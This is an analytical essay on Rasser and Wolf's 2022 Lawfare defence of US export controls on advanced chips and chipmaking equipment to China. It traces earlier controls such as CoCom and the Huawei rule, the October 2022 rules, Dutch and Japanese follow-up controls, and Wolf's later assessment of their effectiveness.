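# Rasser and Wolf's case for export controls on chipmaking equipment to China

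## Earlier export controls and what the two authors drew from them

Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf published *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* on 13 December 2022 in Lawfare, a website on law and national security. The article defends the rules that the United States introduced on 7 October that year to restrict sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Rasser, a former CIA officer, was running the technology programme at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, at the time. Wolf had been the assistant secretary of commerce in charge of export controls from 2010 to 2017. Both men had written about such controls before, and much of that work concerned controls that had failed.

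### Licences and machines

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to supply certain goods, software, technology or services to a given country or user, or for a given use. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on commercial goods and on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Wolf (2024), in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, distinguishes controls by what triggers them. List-based controls depend on the item's specifications, end-use controls on what the buyer will do with the item, and end-user controls on who the buyer is.

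He also distinguishes controls by who imposes them. A unilateral control comes from the United States alone, a plurilateral one from a group of like-minded countries acting together, and a multilateral one from consensus in one of four standing international regimes. The difference matters because a unilateral control can fail both of the tests that Rasser and Wolf apply in the article. A control should be effective, meaning that the goods do not reach China from anywhere, and it should not be counterproductive, meaning that the sale does not simply go to a foreign competitor.

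Chipmaking has unusually many points at which a government can apply such a control. *Export Controls* (2002), a report to the US Senate by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, describes a process of about 250 steps that builds millions of transistors on a wafer of purified silicon. Most equipment firms make machines or materials for only one or two of those steps, so a factory buys from many suppliers, and lacking the machine for one step can stop production. By 2022, according to Rasser and Wolf, companies in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States supplied 90 percent of the machines needed for advanced chips, and China depended on foreign sources for all of them. These machines are therefore a chokepoint, an input with so few suppliers that the suppliers' governments can cut off access to it.

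The best-known of these machines are for lithography, which prints the circuit pattern on the wafer with light. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older generation, use light of 193 nanometres or longer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. A factory without EUV can still produce quite fine features by exposing the same layer several times with DUV, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. A ban on EUV alone therefore makes advanced chipmaking more expensive but still possible, which is why DUV machines were disputed too.

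### CoCom and the four regimes

The first peacetime system for coordinating export controls was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a Congressional Research Service report (Casey 2023), dates it to January 1950, when the United States and eight Western European governments agreed on lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc. Japan, Australia and most NATO members eventually joined. CoCom had no treaty; its members agreed on the lists by consensus, and each wrote them into its own law. A member that wanted to sell certain highly controlled goods to a proscribed country needed the approval of every other member.

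That veto gave each government some assurance that another member would not take the business it had given up. Still, the United States often wanted something close to a total embargo, while the Europeans, who traded more with the East, wanted to control only goods of clear military use. According to Casey, America's partners noticed that it asked for the most exceptions and also cast the most vetoes.

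CoCom closed in March 1994, leaving three regimes with a different purpose: the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1974), the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons (1985) and the Missile Technology Control Regime (1987). A fourth, the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods, followed in 1996. These regimes list items connected with weapons. They do not name a target country, and no member can veto another's sale. Wassenaar has more than forty members, including Russia, and its founding documents rule out action against any particular state. A government that regarded China's chip industry as a danger in itself therefore had no forum where it could raise the issue and get a binding decision.

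### Two generations behind

The United States had not clearly written down its position on China's chip industry, but in March 2001 the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration told GAO investigators that the practice was to keep Chinese chipmaking at least two generations, or three to four years, behind the commercial state of the art. When the investigators put this in a draft, the departments of Commerce, Defense and State all denied that it was policy, although Commerce described the same practice in its detailed comments.

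The practice was not working. China had been seven to ten years behind in 1986, but by 2002 the gap was two years or less. The Wassenaar Arrangement did not help, because the United States was the only member concerned about China's purchases of chipmaking equipment.

Rasser used the episode in CNAS's *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020), a report he wrote with feedback from Wolf. He wrote that the policy was ineffective largely because European and Japanese companies kept selling equipment less than two generations behind the frontier. The 2002 report describes such cases. In May 1998 the Commerce Department refused to let Emcore, of New Jersey, sell a deposition machine to a research institute in Hebei, and the institute bought a similar one from Aixtron in Germany. In 2001 a Californian firm, ETEC, lost an order from the new Chinese chipmaker SMIC while its licence application was under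 review, and SMIC bought from a Swedish supplier.

But Rasser's summary omits that American companies were also selling advanced equipment, with their government's permission. Between 1997 and 2000, US agencies reviewed nearly $1.6 billion worth of applications to export chipmaking equipment and materials to China. They approved 64.6 percent of the equipment applications, and those they denied made up 0.4 percent by value. Licences often set conditions on how the buyer could use the machine, but in five years American officials in China had not once checked whether buyers of chipmaking equipment complied.

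This weakens the case as evidence about unilateral controls, because Washington had hardly imposed any. It cannot show how competitors would have responded if the United States had refused most sales. Rasser's reading can still be partly defended. A senior Wassenaar official told the investigators that only a rule against undercutting, which would require members to refuse exports that another member had refused, could realistically relieve the competitive pressure to approve certain exports. If that pressure explains some of the American approvals, foreign supply did defeat the policy, but earlier in the process than Rasser implies, by leading licensing officers to approve sales before customers had to look elsewhere.

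### The satellite case

Rasser's other main example is about export controls harming the country that imposes them. In 1998 Congress moved commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the strict regime for military goods. According to CNAS, American firms' share of the world market fell from about 75 percent before the change to less than half by 2012. Meanwhile, European manufacturers advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, which supposedly contained no parts covered by the American rules. This suggests that foreign buyers and suppliers learned to do without the United States.

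Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, considers this effect overstated. He starts from different figures, with the American share falling from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005, and covers later years than the earlier studies had. The share was returning to its old level by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, when satellites were still under ITAR. Rasser's numbers came from congressional testimony by the head of the Satellite Industry Association, and Hoffner uses the same association's data, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile without knowing exactly what each counted.

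Some of Hoffner's other objections do not depend on the series. The industry books a satellite's revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order, so revenue from 1996–1998, the years supposedly free of ITAR controls, mostly reflects satellites ordered under the previous ITAR controls. The worst of the fall coincided with the collapse of the dot-com boom. The ITAR-free satellite was also not much of a competitor. Thales Alenia Space had dropped its line by 2013, after American investigators found that its best seller had always contained controlled American parts.

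The evidence still supports the narrower claim that the satellite controls cost American firms some sales. Companies in a 2007 study by the Air Force Research Laboratory put their losses at $2.35 billion over 2003–2006, or about 1 percent of US space revenue, and Hoffner accepts that licensing burdens limited the market. The companies made these estimates themselves, and firms that want looser rules have a reason to estimate high. The satellite case gives reason to expect that chip controls will lead customers to look for alternatives, but it is weak evidence that they will find good ones.

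### The Huawei rule of 2020

The October 2022 rules depend on a legal device taken from the controls on Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. By 2020 Huawei was already on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign parties that exporters may not send American goods to without a licence. But the listing left a large gap for foreign products, which American law controlled mainly on the basis of their American content. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign product was free of US control if its controlled American content stayed below a set share of its value, typically 25 percent. A phone chip made for Huawei in a Taiwanese factory could easily pass that test.

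In August 2020 BIS extended another test, the foreign direct product rule, which concerns how a thing was produced. As Wolf summarises the change, it has two conditions:

1. The foreign item is the product of American technology or software, or of equipment that is itself the product of American technology or software.
2. The item is going to a Huawei company, or a Huawei company is otherwise involved in the transaction.

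If both conditions hold, the seller needs an American licence. The Taiwanese chip falls under US control because of the American equipment used to make it, even if the chip contains nothing American and no American firm takes part in the sale. Rasser and Wolf point out that every chip factory uses at least some American-made equipment, so the first condition is almost always true of chips, and the second limits which sales need a licence. The same kind of rule can cover a whole country's supercomputers if "Huawei" is replaced with a different set of buyers or uses, which is roughly what BIS did later.

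The rule's weakness is its first condition, because a foreign manufacturer can escape the rule by removing American tools from its factory. Rasser's CNAS report, published four months after the August change, collected early signs that companies were considering this. Huawei was planning a chip plant without American technology, and ASML's chief executive said in October 2020 that the company was looking at non-American alternatives for some of its measuring tools. These were still intentions, and replacing the tools is slow. Wolf says explicitly that such a control works well in the short term but becomes less effective as foreign makers design out the American content.

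### Russia, and the proposal for a new regime

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and 37 other countries committed to substantially similar export controls on Russia and Belarus. The controls extended well beyond the four regimes' lists to ordinary industrial and commercial goods that an economy depends on.

In "COCOM's daughter?", a 2022 article in the export-control trade journal WorldECR, Wolf and Emily Weinstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, concluded from this that the arrangement should be made permanent. Allied governments had long told Washington that their laws let them control little more than what the regimes listed, but they had now changed those laws within weeks. Wolf and Weinstein proposed a fifth regime of "techno-democracies", which could act against specific countries and for purposes that the existing regimes exclude,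 such as countering China's policy of using civilian technology to modernise its armed forces. They argued that the existing regimes could not be reformed to do this because changes need consensus and Russia belongs to three of the four.

In return, they proposed that most American extraterritorial controls, such as the foreign direct product rule, no longer apply to exports from countries that joined. Washington had already granted this exemption to its partners in the Russia controls. Without such a group, Wolf and Weinstein expected the United States to keep acting alone, and they thought unilateral controls work for a while but eventually become ineffective and counterproductive.

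The precedent is good evidence of what allied law can do, but weaker evidence of what allied governments will want to do about China. Rasser and Wolf admitted that few occasions for joint action are as clear as an invasion, and that the economic questions about China are far more complicated.

### What the Lawfare article takes from this history

The Lawfare article mentions neither CoCom nor the Russia controls. Leaving out the Russia controls is curious, since Wolf had based a case for allied action on them only seven months before. Rasser and Wolf use other precedents mostly to show what was new in October 2022. The United States had for decades banned the export to China of anything designed or modified for military use, so the new rules could only be about unmodified commercial goods. The Trump administration had granted Huawei and SMIC licences for some older consumer applications,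 whereas the Biden administration announced that it would presume denial for the most advanced chips. The United States had also replaced its unwritten strategy of keeping China a few generations behind with an attempt to freeze China's capabilities where they stood.

Rasser and Wolf use the four regimes to show the limits of existing controls, since none of them listed the machines at issue in October 2022, except for EUV machines. They describe EUV machines as subject to "strict multilateral export controls" for many years, and take the Dutch refusal to ship them to China as a sign of what the Netherlands was willing to do. "Strict" is too strong, because Wassenaar lists EUV machines but lets each member decide where to sell them. The refusal was therefore a Dutch decision, which a later Dutch government could reverse.

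Rasser's position in the article is closer to that of his 2020 CNAS report than it first appears. In the report, he wrote that the United States rarely had the clout to act alone and that it should use export controls more sparingly. Two years later, he endorsed a sweeping set of controls that it had imposed alone. But he had also written in the report that controls work best when they target a country's attempt to replace foreign technology with its own, and when they apply at a chokepoint where the country has no other source. Chipmaking equipment met the first condition in 2022. It met the second only if the Netherlands and Japan joined in, and the article's endorsement depends heavily on the hope that they would.

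### CoCom as a warning

The most thorough argument against taking reassurance from Cold War export controls came later, in *Hard Then, Harder Now*. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), two political scientists at Dartmouth College, used CoCom's record to predict what would go wrong with controls on China.

They expect the controls to expand. CoCom's members meant to restrict a narrow set of military goods, but a modern army draws on the whole economy, and each crisis brought demands for more controls. In the 1980s the US Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. They also expect some restricted goods to reach China despite the controls. In the best-known earlier case, Japan's Toshiba and the Norwegian state arms firm Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers.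 Toshiba had refused at first, but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment. The third problem is damage to alliances. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States extended its sanctions to European companies working on a Soviet gas pipeline, and European governments told those companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts.

Some of their evidence also supports export controls. Philip Hanson, whose study of Soviet technology imports they call authoritative, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. A Pentagon official responsible for the controls estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years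 to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. The leaks were therefore serious, but controls meant to cause delay can be worth having even if they leak a good deal. Lind and Mastanduno answer that the delay owed more to Soviet planning, which could not absorb the technology that spies brought home, and that Chinese firms have no such difficulty. Their comparison of the two economies seems right, but it makes the Soviet case weak evidence for or against controls on China, since neither the delay nor its causes would necessarily be repeated there.

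Leakage also depends on the type of goods being controlled. Many of their present-day examples are chips, which a smuggler can move by the thousand in small boxes. A lithography machine is very large, comes from a handful of makers and needs constant specialist service. The Toshiba case shows that big machines can get through when a supplier is willing, and the CIA believed that the Soviets had illegally acquired hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of equipment for making and designing microelectronics. But a milling machine like those Toshiba sold runs for years with ordinary maintenance, while a smuggled advanced chip tool is much less useful without its maker's engineers.

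Wolf maintained in 2024 that American aims had not changed since the autumn of 2022 and that every revision of the rules had served the same four objectives: to restrict advanced chips, the equipment to make them, computing for artificial intelligence, and supercomputers. Lind and Mastanduno count the revisions as an expansion of the controls. Both descriptions fit the facts, but the unchanged purpose matters little to a Japanese equipment firm that needs licences for a longer list of products each year.

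The two sides come closest to agreeing on unilateral action, which neither expects to last, but they disagree about the remedy. Wolf and Weinstein want a formal regime with a broad mandate that includes human rights and supply chains. Lind and Mastanduno reply to them directly that a formal regime would force allies to choose sides in public, and that a broad mandate would erode the agreement it needs. They would keep the controls few and the arrangements loose. The exemption from American extraterritorial rules gives allies a real incentive to join, but it must be weighed against the Chinese market. The CoCom countries argued for forty years over trade with the Warsaw Pact, which was at most 10 percent of their total trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

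## The October 2022 rules and the argument for their timing

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rules appeared, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced the change of aim behind them. He said in a speech that the United States would abandon the "sliding scale" of staying only a couple of generations ahead. In technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it must keep "as large of a lead as possible". He added that the controls on Russia had shown that export controls could harm an adversary and even weaken its forces over time.

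Most of Sullivan's speech was about extending the US lead over China by speeding up American progress, through subsidies for chip factories, research spending and easier visas for scientists. The rules of 7 October were meant to extend that lead by slowing China down.

### What the rules cover

Rasser and Wolf sort the rules into five parts: advanced chips, the machines that make them, services by Americans, supplies for Chinese toolmakers, and supercomputers. *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), a survey published for the American Society of International Law, also counts five components but groups them by legal instrument. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), supports most of Rasser and Wolf's summary but contains an important control on supplying advanced factories that they leave out.

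The chip controls target the graphics processing units (GPUs) that train AI systems. Supplying them to China requires a licence, which BIS refuses by default. The rule covers a chip only if it meets two thresholds. It must be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, must also be at least 4,800, or 600 trillion 8-bit operations or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The rule also covers other kinds of processor that meet both thresholds, so "GPU" in the article is shorthand.

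Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), explains that the double condition exempts chips for single machines such as games consoles. The condition also made the controls easy to avoid. In early November Nvidia announced the A800, which computes about as fast as its controlled A100 chip but exchanges data at a rate below the limit.

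BIS listed eleven types of deposition equipment, which lay thin films of material on the wafer. One entry covers machines that can put a cobalt layer of 10 nanometres or less on top of metal wiring. The list contains no lithography machines. According to the article, BIS restricted only American machines that had no foreign equivalent at the time, mainly those of Applied Materials and Lam Research, and did not control equipment specific to advanced memory chips.

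Both statements are true of the list, but the rule also has an end-use control. A supplier needs a licence to send any item under American jurisdiction to a Chinese factory for making chips if it knows that the factory makes any of the following:

- logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors;
- NAND flash memory, which stores data long-term, with 128 layers or more;
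- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less.

A supplier that does not know what a factory makes still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment. BIS presumes it will refuse these licences too, but it reviews applications case by case if the factory's owner has its headquarters in the United States or a listed partner country. The rules therefore did apply to advanced memory factories, and they covered ordinary machines that foreign competitors could also supply. Allen wrote at the time that Washington was denying even older equipment to the 14-nanometre plant of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Wolf described the control correctly to the podcaster Jordan Schneider on the weekend after the rules appeared, in *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*. The article left it out, which made American toolmakers look less exposed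 to foreign competition than they were.

The US-persons control uses the same three thresholds. It bars American citizens, permanent residents and companies from helping such factories without a licence, even if the goods are entirely foreign. The article gives its main goal as freezing Chinese logic manufacturing short of 16/14 nanometres, which it calls the last planar generation. That line is misplaced, because SMIC's 14-nanometre process, which Allen says reached mass production in 2022, already used finFETs, three-dimensional transistors whose channel stands up from the surface like a fin. A freeze would have let SMIC keep that production line, but the rules threatened to take it away, so Allen describes them as an attempt to push China below its existing level.

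The controls on supplies for Chinese toolmakers require a licence for anything under American jurisdiction that goes into making chipmaking equipment in China, including many older kinds of equipment. The article's claim that foreign-made supplies remain free of the controls is slightly too strong, because American jurisdiction extends to some foreign goods, such as those with enough controlled American content. Allen considered these supplies the most durable American advantage, since Chinese toolmakers would have to recreate seven decades of work on components.

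The remaining part covers foreign-made items that depend on American technology and are going to a Chinese supercomputer or to any of 28 named organisations. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 million billion double-precision calculations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. The article describes the 28 as companies that supported high-performance computing for China's military, but the group is more mixed and includes universities, seven national supercomputing centres and surveillance firms such as Dahua. All 28 were already on the Entity List, and BIS's introduction gives specific supercomputing or military reasons for 16.

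### The case for acting at once

Rasser and Wolf argue that advanced chipmaking in China is itself a security risk, whatever any particular chip is for. They reason that designing modern weapons takes fast computers, which need advanced chips, and that making those chips takes particular machines and people to service the machines. Under China's policy of military-civil fusion, civilian firms must support the armed forces.

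Wolf granted in the interview that the overwhelming majority of uses are commercial. But attempts to separate civilian buyers from military ones had gone badly. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from selling its Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology, and according to Allen the university kept building supercomputers with Xeons it bought through shell companies. Such evasion is a good reason to apply a chip ban to the whole country.

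Allen also explains why a chip ban needs an equipment ban. Chinese designers could not compete with Nvidia, which by one brokerage's estimate had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, and without customers they could not improve. Banning Nvidia's best chips would give them those customers, so the ban makes sense only if Chinese designers cannot get competing chips made. The foreign direct product rule keeps them from using factories abroad, and the equipment controls are supposed to prevent advanced production at home. Rasser and Wolf's case therefore depends on control of the equipment chokepoint, which the United States shared with the Netherlands and Japan.

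The article argues that Washington could not wait for the Dutch and the Japanese because Nvidia's H100, a much better chip than the A100, came out that October, and delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire it. This justifies prompt action on chips but not on equipment. BIS had already restricted high-end chips through letters to Nvidia and AMD at the end of August, so it could have kept those restrictions in place while it negotiated about equipment.

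Allen's account suggests a better reason for haste. Once the letters had gone out, Chinese chip designers had a protected market, and every month of access to foreign machines helped them serve it. The risk of stockpiling was another reason. Wolf said in the interview, but not in the article, that companies ship goods before the rules arrive if the government signals its plans too clearly. Allen reports that Chinese firms were already buying far more machines than expected demand required, and long talks with two other governments would have given them more time. The American Society of International Law survey records a 40 percent fall in Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment in November, but some of that fall may reflect earlier stockpiling.

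Rasser and Wolf also expected that acting unilaterally would help persuade the allies. American officials had discussed equipment controls with the Dutch and Japanese governments since Biden took office, without reaching an agreement. By restricting its own companies first, the United States showed that it had "skin in the game". This should reassure an ally that suspects the Americans of seeking a commercial advantage. But it also makes refusing to join more profitable, because a Dutch or Japanese competitor can take the orders an American firm has to turn down. Wolf admitted this in the interview, and said he had seen foreign companies legally do business closed to Americans.

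In the autumn of 2022, it was unclear whether foreign competitors would gain from the American controls. ASM International (ASMI), a Dutch maker of deposition tools, expected them to cut its sales in China by 40 percent, even though the Dutch government had not agreed to any controls. China provided about 16 percent of ASMI's revenue, so the loss would have been roughly 6 percent of the total.

### The "quiet masterstroke"

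Rasser and Wolf praise the US-persons control most. Chipmaking machines depend on their makers' engineers, so withdrawing the engineers affects production lines that are already running, whereas a ban on new machines leaves a factory with the ones it already has. Within days, ASML and Naura, a Beijing toolmaker, took American staff off servicing and development work. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* counts at least 43 senior executives of Chinese chip firms who were American citizens and might have to choose between their jobs and their citizenship.

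Congress had let BIS regulate Americans' activities, as distinct from the goods they ship, when those activities supported one of a short list of purposes, such as nuclear weapons, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. The restriction generally applied only to people who knew their work served one of those purposes. BIS avoided this knowledge requirement by using its power to inform the public that an activity requires a licence because it could involve such support. It reasoned that advanced chips are useful for designing these weapons, and that military-civil fusion makes it hard to tell where a chip will end up. BIS concluded that helping any advanced chip factory in China could contribute to these weapons, even if the helper cannot know it.

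The article puts this more strongly, calling such help "essentially" support for weapons development. BIS's "could" is easier to defend but is a weak basis for asking other governments to do the same. They have comparable "catch-all" powers over their own citizens, but to use them here, they would have to accept the same inference about factories that mostly make commercial products. Rasser and Wolf thought this was probably too much to ask.

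An American company cannot evade the control by sending foreign staff, because the company is itself a US person. A foreign company can, and Rasser and Wolf acknowledge that Tokyo Electron and ASMI have many capable engineers with no American passport or green card. The control is therefore strongest where only an American company can service a machine, and much weaker where a foreign manufacturer can replace its American engineers with colleagues who are not US persons. Manufacturers can also train more of these engineers over time. Rasser and Wolf's account supports the word "masterstroke" for the short term, but they say the long-term effect depends on allies restricting their citizens too.

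### Waiting for more leverage

Some opponents argued that the United States had used its advantage too early. The computing needed for the final training run of an AI model was doubling about every ten months. At that rate it grows 64-fold in five years, so a ban imposed in 2027 would deprive Chinese developers of computing when they needed it far more than in 2022.

Rasser and Wolf reply that nobody can forecast China's progress well enough to pick the best moment, especially now that Beijing hides more and joint research is shrinking. This is reasonable, but the uncertainty also makes it hard to know whether October 2022 was the right moment. Uncertainty favours early action mainly because the United States can lift a ban later but cannot recall machines that China has already installed.

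They also argue that the trend may not last. High costs give researchers a reason to find methods that need less data and computing, and Chinese developers can rent computing power abroad, which the rules did not generally prohibit. Both points reduce the leverage the United States could expect later, but they also reduce the value of a chip ban in 2022. If Chinese developers can train good models on fewer chips, or on chips rented abroad, withholding chips achieves less whenever it starts. Rasser and Wolf use the rental loophole to argue against waiting, but it is at least as much a defect in the rules they defend.

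The International Center for Law and Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* later raised a more useful question, whether advanced AI will arrive before China can make its own chips. If it does, early controls could limit how widely China can use such systems when it matters most. If AI takes much longer, China may have replaced the foreign chips by then, and American companies will have lost the revenue for nothing. The growth in training costs does not answer this question. Someone who expects powerful AI soon has a stronger case for the October rules than the article's, which does not rely on any date.

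### Indigenisation

The other objection is that controls speed up indigenisation, the replacement of foreign technology with a country's own. Rasser and Wolf accept that the rules would increase Beijing's desire for self-reliance, but reply that China "cannot will its way to autarky". China had missed the targets it set in 2015, corruption had held back its chip sector, and it lacked components, skilled people and know-how that money alone could not buy. *A Seismic Shift* supports their argument with a Boston Consulting Group estimate that a self-sufficient chip supply chain would cost any country $1 trillion. It adds that Taiwan and South Korea built their industries with foreign equipment and engineers.

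The missed targets are weaker evidence than they seem, because China missed them while its factories could still buy most foreign machines. A factory manager who can order from Applied Materials has little reason to risk production on an untested Chinese tool. The controls remove that choice, giving Chinese toolmakers the customers they lacked. Allen's reasoning about chip designers also applies to these toolmakers. He answered that the toolmakers would lose American components too, but this holds only to the extent that they cannot find those components elsewhere.

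China also would not need full self-sufficiency to weaken the controls. It could replace a few of the restricted machines and keep importing the rest. Informed people disagreed greatly about how long this would take. Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive, had said in 2021 that China would be able to do everything itself in 15 years. Tudor Brown, a former independent director of SMIC, thought the controls would slow China by two to five years. Wennink had a commercial interest in selling machines to China, which is a reason to treat his warning with some caution, but neither man expected the controls to have no effect.

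Delaying China might be enough. William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce who worked at CSIS, argued that complete denial was impossible. Reinsch (2020) proposed a more modest goal, that an adversary should need ten years instead of five to acquire a technology and pay ten times as much, while the United States used the time to move ahead. By that standard, Rasser and Wolf need to show only that the delay is worth more than the lost sales and the stimulus to Chinese suppliers, not that China will fail. They do not estimate any of these effects.

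Rasser and Wolf take one side effect of the controls seriously. Beijing might invest in older chips, at 28 nanometres, and undercut foreign producers on price. Cars, consumer electronics and some weapons use these chips, so Chinese dominance would create a new dependence. They mention a pending law that would bar federal contractors from supplying the government with products containing chips from three Chinese firms, but note that everyone else could still buy them.

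### Reinsch's criticism and Rasser's own test

Reinsch was unusual among the critics in agreeing that the old policy no longer worked. In CSIS's *Export Control*, written soon after the rules came out, he credited it with decades of success, during which American firms sold to China, spent the profits on the next generation of products, and gave Beijing little reason to develop its own. Xi Jinping's pursuit of self-reliance had undermined that arrangement. But Reinsch was surprised that the administration had not first secured the cooperation of the main allied producers, since the benefits would be much smaller without it. He also worried that lost sales in China would slow American research.

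In the earlier interview, Wolf himself argued that high-technology companies need foreign sales to pay for research, which sometimes takes 20 to 40 percent of their income. The article presents this argument only as something Dutch executives might say. Wolf's law practice advises American companies affected by the rules, and those companies would generally prefer controls that also apply to their competitors. His insistence on allied controls fits that interest, though he also approved of Washington's decision to go first, which goes against it.

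In his 2020 CNAS report, Rasser had complained that American policymakers used export controls as if the United States still had overwhelming technological dominance. He made an exception for chokepoints where the target has no other supplier. The chip controls fit this exception well, because the foreign direct product rule leaves China no other source. The eleven listed deposition tools fit it on the day the rules came out, but perhaps not for long. According to the article, Tokyo Electron and ASMI could produce substitutes within months, and Chinese factories might have them as early as 2023. The broader end-use control fell outside the exception from the start wherever a foreign company already sold a comparable machine outside American jurisdiction.

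Rasser's test permits unilateral action on equipment only as a temporary measure. American officials similarly conceded in briefings that the controls would lose effectiveness if other countries did not join. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, expected an agreement before foreign firms could develop equivalent equipment. But Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said an agreement might take up to nine months, which left little or no margin if the article correctly estimated how long those firms would need.

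The breadth of the case against China made agreement harder. Chorzempa (2020), an economist writing in a CNAS series on export controls, had predicted that controls would work best against well-defined threats that other supplier countries also recognised, and would be less likely to work if they aimed to hold back China's technological development in general. Rasser and Wolf wanted the democracies to prevent China from building a world-class chip industry, which is very close to the aim that Chorzempa expected other countries to reject. They report that the Dutch government was willing to stop exports to military users but apparently found the danger from commercial chipmaking too indirect. They advised sharing more American intelligence with The Hague and assuring ASML and ASMI that new factories in the United States would make up for lost sales in China.

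## Whether the Netherlands and Japan would follow

Rasser and Wolf expected the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict equipment exports, but probably not their citizens' work for Chinese chip factories. They cited a press report that a deal on equipment could come as early as January 2023. They warned that without a deal, Tokyo Electron and ASM International could be supplying substitute tools to Chinese factories that same year. Controls on citizens' work seemed to them "a bridge too far", and the US government was apparently not asking for them. The Dutch government was the one to win over, because the Japanese government was more sympathetic but had no reason to act before the Dutch did.

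### The equipment lists of 2023

The three governments reportedly reached an outline agreement at the end of January 2023, the earliest month that the press report had named. In *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I*, his testimony to a House subcommittee that May, Wolf (2023) described Dutch and Japanese controls as still to come. The two governments issued them separately that summer, each listing particular machines for making advanced logic chips. The Dutch list included some DUV lithography machines, which the American list of October 2022 had left out.

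The United States followed its allies on machine controls as well as leading them. In October 2023, BIS revised its own list, which then mostly matched the Dutch and Japanese lists.

The warning about substitute tools was never properly tested, because both allies gave their companies a grace period and then required licences for the listed machines. Tokyo Electron and ASM International could sell freely for at least half of 2023.

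In the spring of 2024 Britain, France, Spain and Japan each controlled further items, among them chipmaking equipment, electron microscopes for inspecting chips, and quantum computers. The Wassenaar Arrangement would probably have listed most of these if Russia and a few other members had not blocked it, and officials nicknamed the approach "Wassenaar minus one". The Dutch government extended its controls to more DUV machines in September 2024 and to some measuring and inspection tools in April 2025. These separate national controls are much less than the formal regime that Wolf and Weinstein proposed in 2022, but Wolf counted them as a victory for BIS, and the looser form is probably easier for most allies to accept.

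### One factory and two suppliers

These controls all depend on the type of machine. In May 2024, Wolf testified that no other country had adopted the American controls that depend on what a Chinese factory makes, who owns it, or who services its machines.

Suppose that a Chinese-owned factory making logic chips below the 16/14-nanometre line wants a deposition machine and a contract to keep it running. It asks an American toolmaker and a Japanese or Dutch rival that sells something similar. Under the rules as they stood in May 2024, the two companies were in these positions:

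| What the factory wants | American toolmaker | Japanese or Dutch rival |
|---|---|---|
| A machine on the control lists | Needs a licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse | Needs a licence from its own government, which decides for itself |
| A machine on no list | Needs a licence because of what the factory makes | Needs no licence at home |
| Engineers to install and maintain the machine | Needs a licence, even if nothing in the machine is American | Needs no licence at home |
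| American-made spare parts | Needs a licence | Needs an American licence too |

The factory will buy the unlisted machine and years of maintenance from the rival. It will get its production line, and the American company will lose the income.

The rival also needs an American licence if its machine falls under American jurisdiction, for example because it has enough controlled American content. The example also assumes that a similar machine exists. American controls still work on their own where only an American company makes the tool and knows how to service it.

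BIS weakened the US-persons control in October 2023 by exempting Americans who work for companies headquartered in allied countries. An American engineer whom ASML had taken off Chinese work a year earlier could return to it. The exemption spared allied companies and their American staff much trouble, but it also removed one of the few ways the control had affected those companies.

### Wolf's verdict in 2024

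Wolf used the Lawfare article's two tests to judge the controls, asking whether they were effective and whether they were counterproductive. He had explained in 2023 that counterproductive controls do more harm than the lost sales alone, because a foreign competitor that takes over the business can spend the income on research and eventually displace the American company. Uncertainty about what Washington will restrict next does similar damage because it gives customers a reason to avoid American parts altogether.

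He thought the shared equipment lists would be "quite effective" at delaying advanced chipmaking in China, although they had only begun to take effect in 2023. He thought the same of the foreign direct product rules, the American controls on foreign goods made with American technology, at least until manufacturers found ways around them. By contrast, he thought the controls that the United States alone imposed on end uses, end users and services had been disruptive and would work for a while, but were "quickly becoming ineffective". He believed they were already counterproductive where American law could not in practice reach the foreign competitor.

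Within eighteen months, one of the two men who had called the US-persons control a masterstroke listed it among the parts that were losing their effect. The article had said that the control's long-term value depended on allied controls over services, so this was not quite a reversal. But the article had also found "room for optimism" that other countries would follow, and none had adopted controls on services.

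Wolf described his evidence for this verdict as anecdotes and impressions. He argued that nobody needs economic data to show that the controls are ineffective, because the lack of equivalent allied controls settles the question. It does not entirely settle it, because a Japanese company that is free to replace an American one may still need many years to do so for some machines. Wolf said he could share little data on lost business, since companies keep such figures private. BIS could not provide the data either, because it lacked the staff to evaluate most of its own controls. Wolf had been asking Congress to fund an office to do this.

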